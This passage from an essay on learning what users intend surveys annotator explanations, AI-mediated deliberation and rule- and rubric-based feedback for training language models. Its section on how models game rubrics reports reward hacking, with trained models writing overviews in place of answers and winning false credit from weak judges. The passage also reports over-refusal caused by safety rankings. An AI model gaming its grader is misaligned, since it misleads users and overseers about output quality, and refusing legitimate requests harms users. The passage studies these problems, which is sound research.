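All of these methods assume that people can report their reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of AI outputs and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation showed the rejected output as if it were the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an output that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting him with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected output, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

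Psychologists have known about such explanations for decades. *Aligning to Illusions* also recounts a study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The swaps cast as much doubt on rankings as on reasons. If people don't notice that someone has reversed their choice, the choice may not have expressed much of a preference either. But the swaps were hard to notice, because participants could no longer see the two outputs side by side. Some explanations also fitted the person's original choice better than the output on the page, so a few people apparently still gave their real reasons.

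Other people can also test a stated reason. If the man blames the stairs, his sister can offer him a restaurant on the ground floor. If he still refuses, he probably had another reason, such as the cost. The GATE study ran a version of this test by using what people had said to predict new judgements, and the predictions improved. This wouldn't have happened if people's answers had been entirely made up, though it doesn't show that every reason was the real one.

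The order of the questions may matter too. *Aligning to Illusions* recommends having people state their criteria before they choose, so that they can't invent the criteria to fit the choice. The participants in OpenAI's study ranked the outputs first and explained afterwards.

### Intentions that form when someone asks

Another objection is that discussion creates the intention it is supposed to uncover. If the man had not thought about the party, questions about his mother's comfort might lead him to a plan he would not otherwise have made.

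Much research on the psychology of choice suggests that any method of asking can do this. Ghafouri and colleagues review experiments in which people preferred one option when they chose between two but gave the other a higher score when they rated each separately. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", even though the two mean the same thing. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers to the same questions at other times.

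If someone's preference depends on whether she is choosing or rating, she may not have had one before she was asked. Unstable answers can also affect what a developer concludes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

So there is no special reason to think rankings reveal what people wanted before anyone asked. Discussion at least gives people more considerations than a quick comparison does, and a chance to reject them. On Bratman's account, intentions are plans, and forming one through deliberation is not suspicious, since people normally decide what to do that way. If the man decides on the restaurant after talking it through, he now intends to go there, and a model that books a table is following his intention.

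This reply works well for a conversation with a user but less well for training data. An annotator who spends fifteen minutes reflecting on birthdays may conclude that a host should always put the guest's independence first. The model will then serve users who haven't done this, and some of them will want lunch at home. A developer could say that the model follows what users *would* want if they thought about it, but that is closer to what Gabriel calls informed preferences than to any intention those users have.

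### Who steers the discussion

If discussion helps form people's intentions, whoever runs it has some power over the result. This risk is greatest in the moral graph study, where GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants could answer only yes, no or not sure. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could test this by showing other participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also judged that person wiser, the graph's arrow between the two values would reflect the writing more than the values.

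The other studies tested for steering and found little. Li and colleagues found no shift in the later judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed, compared with those of people who had written alone. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far the machine's statements leaned to one side and how far a group moved that way. These results are reassuring about bias towards a particular opinion, but they don't address pressure towards agreement itself.

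Critics of the Habermas Machine have focused on that pressure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Elster had a related worry that people may agree because they conform, not because an argument has persuaded them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, since members may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement.

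The system's design can also favour some members over others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Their simulated votes would then be wrong even though every vote counted equally. Developers can at least inspect and change the voting rule, for example to give more weight to whoever objects most, but participants in the experiments did not choose the rule.

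### How many people can take part

Asking people for their reasons takes longer than asking them to choose between two outputs. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of the US system for allocating kidneys, which officials redesigned after extensive public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

Language models make this much faster, but it is still slow compared with how training data is usually collected. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the moral graph process, and the Habermas Machine took about as long for each question. Interviewing just one person for 15 minutes about each of the roughly 33,000 requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take 8,250 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

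Developers might need fewer interviews if reasons carry over from one request to another. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants values that other people had expressed about different questions. Participants judged these values wise to apply 38.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for values about their own question. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the values shown partly for their similarity to the participant's own, which would make values from other questions look more relevant than if they had been chosen at random.

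People's time remains a limit even with more computing power. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. To do this well, the representative would have to know how its user would respond to an argument the user had never heard. The man's representative could argue for lunch at home because of the stairs, but if another representative mentioned the lift, the man's representative would have to judge whether that would change his mind.

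## Writing the intention down as rules

Interviews and discussions take up people's time for every new question. A developer can save much of that time by writing down what a good output must do, then having people or models check outputs against the text. This is called rule-based feedback. Users can read the rules and object to them, which is harder with a reward model's scores. But the rules have to match what users intend, and somebody has to write and apply them.

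### Instructions to annotators

The simplest place to put a rule is in the instructions that annotators read before ranking outputs. InstructGPT's annotators had guidelines, whereas Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers for one early dataset use their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmfulness", as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

Vague instructions can produce rankings that fail the user. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe annotators who ranked outputs for requests about self-harm. Some favoured outputs with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

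Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide whether to invite annotators to give their own opinions (descriptive annotation) or ask them all to apply one standard (prescriptive annotation). When annotators give opinions, their disagreement may be what the developer wanted to learn, but if they disagree when applying a standard, someone has made a mistake or the standard is unclear.

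Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, found that even a clear rule gives different results depending on how the question is asked. Some people judged whether a picture or text had certain features, such as an aggressive-looking dog. Others saw a rule against those features and judged whether the picture or text broke it. The first group reported features more often than the second reported violations, and models trained on the first group's answers judged more harshly. People seem to be more lenient when they know they are deciding whether someone broke a rule. A developer who breaks an intention into features and has annotators check for each one may therefore get a stricter verdict than the same annotators would have given if they had judged the output as a whole.

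### Judging against a named rule

Annotators can also answer a separate question about each rule. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind used this approach for Sparrow, a chatbot that looks up information, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They wrote 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. An annotator received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether it had. In a different task, annotators picked the best of several replies. The researchers trained one reward model to predict broken rules and others to predict the annotators' picks, and used both kinds in reinforcement learning. After training, people got Sparrow to break the rule in 8% of their attempts.

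Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper of that name, puts the rule into the comparison. A language model compares two outputs against a principle drawn from a list and picks the output that fits it better. These choices train a reward model in the usual way. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of "harmful" to the language model.

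### Scoring separate statements

Their own method, which they developed at OpenAI, uses narrower rules. They broke a safety policy into statements that are either true or false of an output, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's values. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned from comparisons of how helpful outputs are:

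$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four outputs for each request. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the four outputs were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an output with the forbidden content. The policy determined how to rank them, and the researchers chose weights that made the total rewards follow that order.

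They compared this with training on rankings by annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. Members of the research team then judged the outputs without knowing which model had produced them:

| Training | Outputs without unsafe content | Legitimate requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With annotators' safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
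| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules scored 97.1 and the annotators' rankings 91.7 on a measure that combines the two columns. The rules produced a model that refused far fewer requests it should have answered, though it was not the safest model. It may have refused fewer of these requests because a written policy can specify where refusing should stop, while rankings can only show this through examples. The method also needs a capable judge. The smallest model the researchers tried judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

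### A rubric for the grant application

A safety policy covers many requests, but what one user wants usually needs a list of its own, called a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. If *c* is 1 when an output meets a criterion and 0 when it does not, the score is:

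$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The researcher who wanted a blunt verdict on her grant application received output A, which praised her topic and smoothed some wording, and output B, which said that the budget was missing and the application was not ready. A developer might score them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the most serious problem | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
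| Gives a clear verdict | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests specific changes to the text | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids praise she did not ask for | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.10** | **0.90** |

B wins easily, and the table shows why, which a click on B would not.

Now suppose her draft says "budget to follow", so she wants an opinion on the rest. The developer replaces the top criterion with "comments on the parts she has written", which A meets and B does not. B still wins, by 0.55 to 0.45, because its clear verdict and lack of praise together outweigh the only essential criterion. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. They got their best results by having a judge model read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, but that score doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

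### From a checklist to a trained model

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, describe a full training method:

1. Take a request that a real user sent to a chatbot.
2. Have several small models write outputs of varying quality, and have a large model list the ways in which an output could fail, as yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.
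3. Add one question to every checklist, with a weight of 100, about whether the output addresses the request directly and suits its context.
4. Have the model that is to be trained write two outputs.
5. For each output and question, have a judge model give a score from 0 to 100. Do this 25 times and take the average. If a program can check the answer exactly, such as whether a word appears, average its result with the judge's.
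6. Combine the scores for each output using the weights.
7. Keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.
8. Label the higher-scoring output "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist gives a weight of 100 to whether the text contains the word and 75 to whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence. The reasons determine each output's label, but the model being trained receives only the labels.

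### Rules in the model's own reasoning

In these methods only the judge reads the rules. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught the rules to the model itself. The model first answered requests that included the relevant part of a safety policy, reasoning about how the policy applied. A judge model that also had the policy selected good examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall the rules when they matter. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the judge to score new answers.

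The written text can also be the user's intention itself. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took 1,275 requests that were hard to classify as safe or harmful. For each request, annotators wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve, then judged whether the request was harmful. Models learned to state the intention before giving a verdict. Rewarding a model for both stating the intention faithfully and reaching the right verdict gave the best average results on five safety tests.

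In one version, Ferrao and colleagues trained on pairs in which both outputs reached the correct verdict but only the preferred one described the intention correctly. These pairs carry information about the intention because the outputs differ in how they describe it. However, annotators inferred the intentions from the text, and no user confirmed those inferences. A judge model labeled some descriptions as unfaithful, and its labels matched an expert's on 74% of a sample.

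Comparisons therefore remain part of several rule-based methods:

| Method | Where the rule enters | Use of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | A yes-or-no question about one conversation | A separate task for overall quality |
| Constitutional AI | The question that the AI annotator answers | Every label is a comparison |
| Rule-based rewards | A score added to the reward model's | To train the reward model and set the weights |
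| Checklists | A score for each output | To turn the scores into training pairs |
| Rubrics as rewards | A score for each output | None |
| Deliberative alignment | The model's reasoning and the judge's score | None in the stages described above |

### Tests against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues trained copies of a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using either checklists or one of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to decide which outputs to prefer:

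| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: explicit format instructions | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench: every constraint met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard: wins against GPT-4 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval: wins against GPT-4 | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

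Only the checklists improved every score. On FollowBench they helped most with constraints on content, such as a request to take inflation into account when discussing interest rates. The share of these requests on which the model met every constraint rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists and fell to 52.8% with Skywork. This suggests that checklists train a model to attend to the whole request.

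The first three tests favour checklists, though, because they measure whether outputs meet requirements that could go on a checklist. Skywork did slightly better on one test of everyday requests and much better on the other. The checklist judge was also a larger model than either reward model. Its size probably doesn't explain everything, since the same judge without a checklist lowered the scores on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench.

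The checklists were worse than the reward models at predicting which of two outputs people had marked as better. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Skywork reward model. A signal can apparently match people's rankings less well and still be better for training a model to follow requests.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to pairs directly. Its judge model first lists how two outputs differ, then writes criteria for that pair under a general guideline. It scores the comparison on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. Models trained with this system averaged 71.3 over five tests, compared with 69.4 when the rubric scored outputs one at a time and 68.4 with an ordinary reward model. Most of the gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose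 from 43.8 to 54.4, and the score on EQ-Bench fell by a point. The judge had 235 billion parameters, so its size, as well as the rules, may have helped.

They also compared a rubric judge and a reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward model had learned from 26 million preference pairs, while the judge had no special training:

| Test | Rubric judge | Reward model |
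|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench: content despite differences in style | 92.4 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench: complex reasoning | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench 2: a broad mix | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| People's preferences in Chinese | 73.5 | 76.4 |

Rules seem to help a judge look past style, but rankings are still slightly better at predicting what people prefer. An explicit rule is also of little use to a judge that cannot check whether a response follows it. The small judge did worst on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, scoring 26.9%, while the reward model scored 50.0% in the tests by Malik and colleagues.

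Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that a rubric's content matters as much as having one, though they did not compare rubrics with reward models. They trained models on medical conversations, then scored the models on other conversations using physicians' criteria. Rubrics written by a language model that was given a good answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics. When the language model wrote rubrics without the good answer, the score was 32.0%, about the same as the 31.7% from a judge that had the answer but no rubric.

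### How models game a rubric

Training a model against a rubric raises its score whether or not its outputs get better. Viswanathan and colleagues saw an early sign of this when models began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, so every checklist includes the extra question about whether the response addresses the request directly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem on medical and scientific questions. One cause is an inaccurate judge. They trained a model against either a weaker judge or a better one, and had three leading models check the same outputs against the same rubrics. Of the medical criteria for which the trained model newly gained credit from the weaker judge, all three rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the better judge, the figure stayed between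 15% and 21%. In about a third of the false credits, the output had met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might give full credit for naming the missing budget when the criterion also required the output to explain how to fix it.

The rubric can also be flawed. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the medical model's outputs from before and after training with the better judge. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they were not. Training had improved completeness by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

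About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. A model trained on such rubrics might give the grant researcher a long list of everything an application could lack, with the budget somewhere in the middle. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The judges without a rubric were also language models, whose tastes may differ from a patient's, though a patient who wanted a fuller answer probably wouldn't have wanted more mistakes in it.

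Overlapping criteria make this even easier, because one sentence can earn credit twice. *CDRRM* (2026) identifies such overlap as a common fault in generated rubrics. Among the proposed remedies, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that a model never trains on quite the same rubric twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects before training starts. Neither would add a criterion that the rubric's author hadn't thought of.

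### Constitutions and specifications

Some rules are meant for every conversation. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it using Constitutional AI. The model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff, and did about as well on language and maths tasks.

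Companies' published documents now say a good deal about users' aims. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should consider what a person wants from the exchange, the goal behind her request, and the unstated standards she would expect an answer to meet. Claude should also care about her wellbeing and respect her right to make her own decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, without going beyond what the user asked for.

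A model that followed either document would look for the aim behind the grant researcher's request, and that aim is much closer to what philosophers mean by an intention than "output B is better" is. But people write a constitution before they know who will ask for what, so they can tell a model to look for the user's aim but not what that aim is. A rubric for a single request can state the aim, if its writer has guessed it correctly.

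### Conflicts, gaps and discretion

General principles often fail to settle which output is better. Buyl and colleagues use the term "discretion" for the freedom this leaves to annotators, whether people or models. They took 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project and had GPT-4o judge which of two outputs each principle favoured, if either, for pairs from two safety datasets. There are three possible results:

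- The principles agree, because at least one favours an output and none favours the other.
- They conflict, as when being helpful favours "take an aspirin" and referring people to experts favours "see a doctor".
- They are all indifferent.

The principles conflicted for 15% to 20% of pairs. Making them more specific would reduce conflict but leave more pairs that no principle covers, and adding principles would do the reverse.

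Even when the principles agreed on the better output, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in a second. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some probably were, but the annotators were never given this list of principles and may have had good reasons that were not on it. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles, and the researchers acknowledge that applying even one, such as rejecting cruelty, can take discretion.

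They then worked out how annotators ranked the principles, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of outputs. If *w* is the priority of a principle, the chance that an annotator sides with one principle over another that conflicts with it is:

$$P(\text{sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

In the harmlessness dataset, annotators gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech, though no principle won every time. Two reward models trained on these choices put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the annotators. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, hardly different from before the training. These last figures come from asking the language models to choose between outputs, and a model might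 follow different priorities when it writes.

Judges in court have discretion too. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a rule either applies or does not, whereas principles have weight and a judge has to balance them. But judges work more slowly than annotators, and later courts can review and correct their decisions. An annotator's choice comes with no explanation, and once a developer has trained a model on it, the model can repeat it in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record annotators' reasons for their discretionary choices.

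### What people can recognise but not define

A more basic objection is that people can often recognize a good output but cannot say what makes it good. Leike and colleagues used this argument to support learning intentions from feedback. The researcher may know at once which of two opening paragraphs she wants to send, but any rule she wrote for it, such as "confident but not boastful", would leave the judge to decide what is boastful.

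Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people are reasonably good at defining rational principles but rather bad at acting on them, so developers should rely on stated principles rather than observed behaviour where they can. Collecting more data does not reduce many biases in behaviour, such as a tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

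As evidence, Rodemann and colleagues cite a finding that people's preferences in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. This does not show whether the stated or the observed preferences are mistaken, and the answer probably depends on the subject. Someone whose preferences form a cycle would do well to trust the principle that preferences should not form one. But the participant in the study by Li and colleagues who accepted an email address that broke their own rule had probably written a bad rule.

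### Letting rules and cases correct each other

Legal systems use both rules and cases. A legislature passes a statute, courts apply it to situations that nobody foresaw, later courts follow those decisions, and the legislature can amend the statute if it dislikes the results. Developers can combine written rules with rankings in much the same way.

Jia and colleagues did this with the general guideline from which their judge writes its criteria. A language model proposed additions, deletions and rewordings. The judge then applied each new version to about 2,000 pairs that people had ranked, and the versions that matched the most rankings went through to the next round. The final guideline raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%, and on people's preferences in Chinese from 74.6% to 82.3%. For specialised subjects, people reviewed disagreements between the judge and the annotators,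 and approved only rule changes that stated a reusable principle, so that the guideline did not turn into a list of exceptions. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training, in response to the trained model's mistakes on the original requests and on altered versions of them.

Rules can also correct rankings. A reward model trained on annotators' safety rankings led to too many refusals. When Mu and colleagues added their rule-based rewards to it, unnecessary refusals fell by 16%.

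In the grant example, a developer might start with the rule that an output should name the most serious problem first. If annotators keep preferring A when the draft says "budget to follow", she can add that the problem should be one the user doesn't already know about. She can then check whether the new rule still fits the earlier cases. If an annotator later prefers flattery to a verdict the user needed, the rule gives her a reason to question that ranking.

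This is a good reply to the objection that rules have gaps, but revising rules to fit rankings brings back the rankings' ambiguity. Either "be brief" or "cite sources" would have matched the librarian's first three choices. People can read a written rule, though, and notice that it is the wrong one. Precedents are also more informative than ranked pairs, because judges usually explain their decisions, and lawyers can argue about whether the explanation covers a new case.

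When a rule and a ranking disagree, someone still has to decide which to change. The rubrics in these tests came from language models, physicians and other experts, not from the users whose requests they covered. A model could show the researcher a short rubric before giving its verdict, and she could cross out the line about praise or add that she knows about the budget. The rubric would then record some of what she intends, but only the parts she noticed and corrected.
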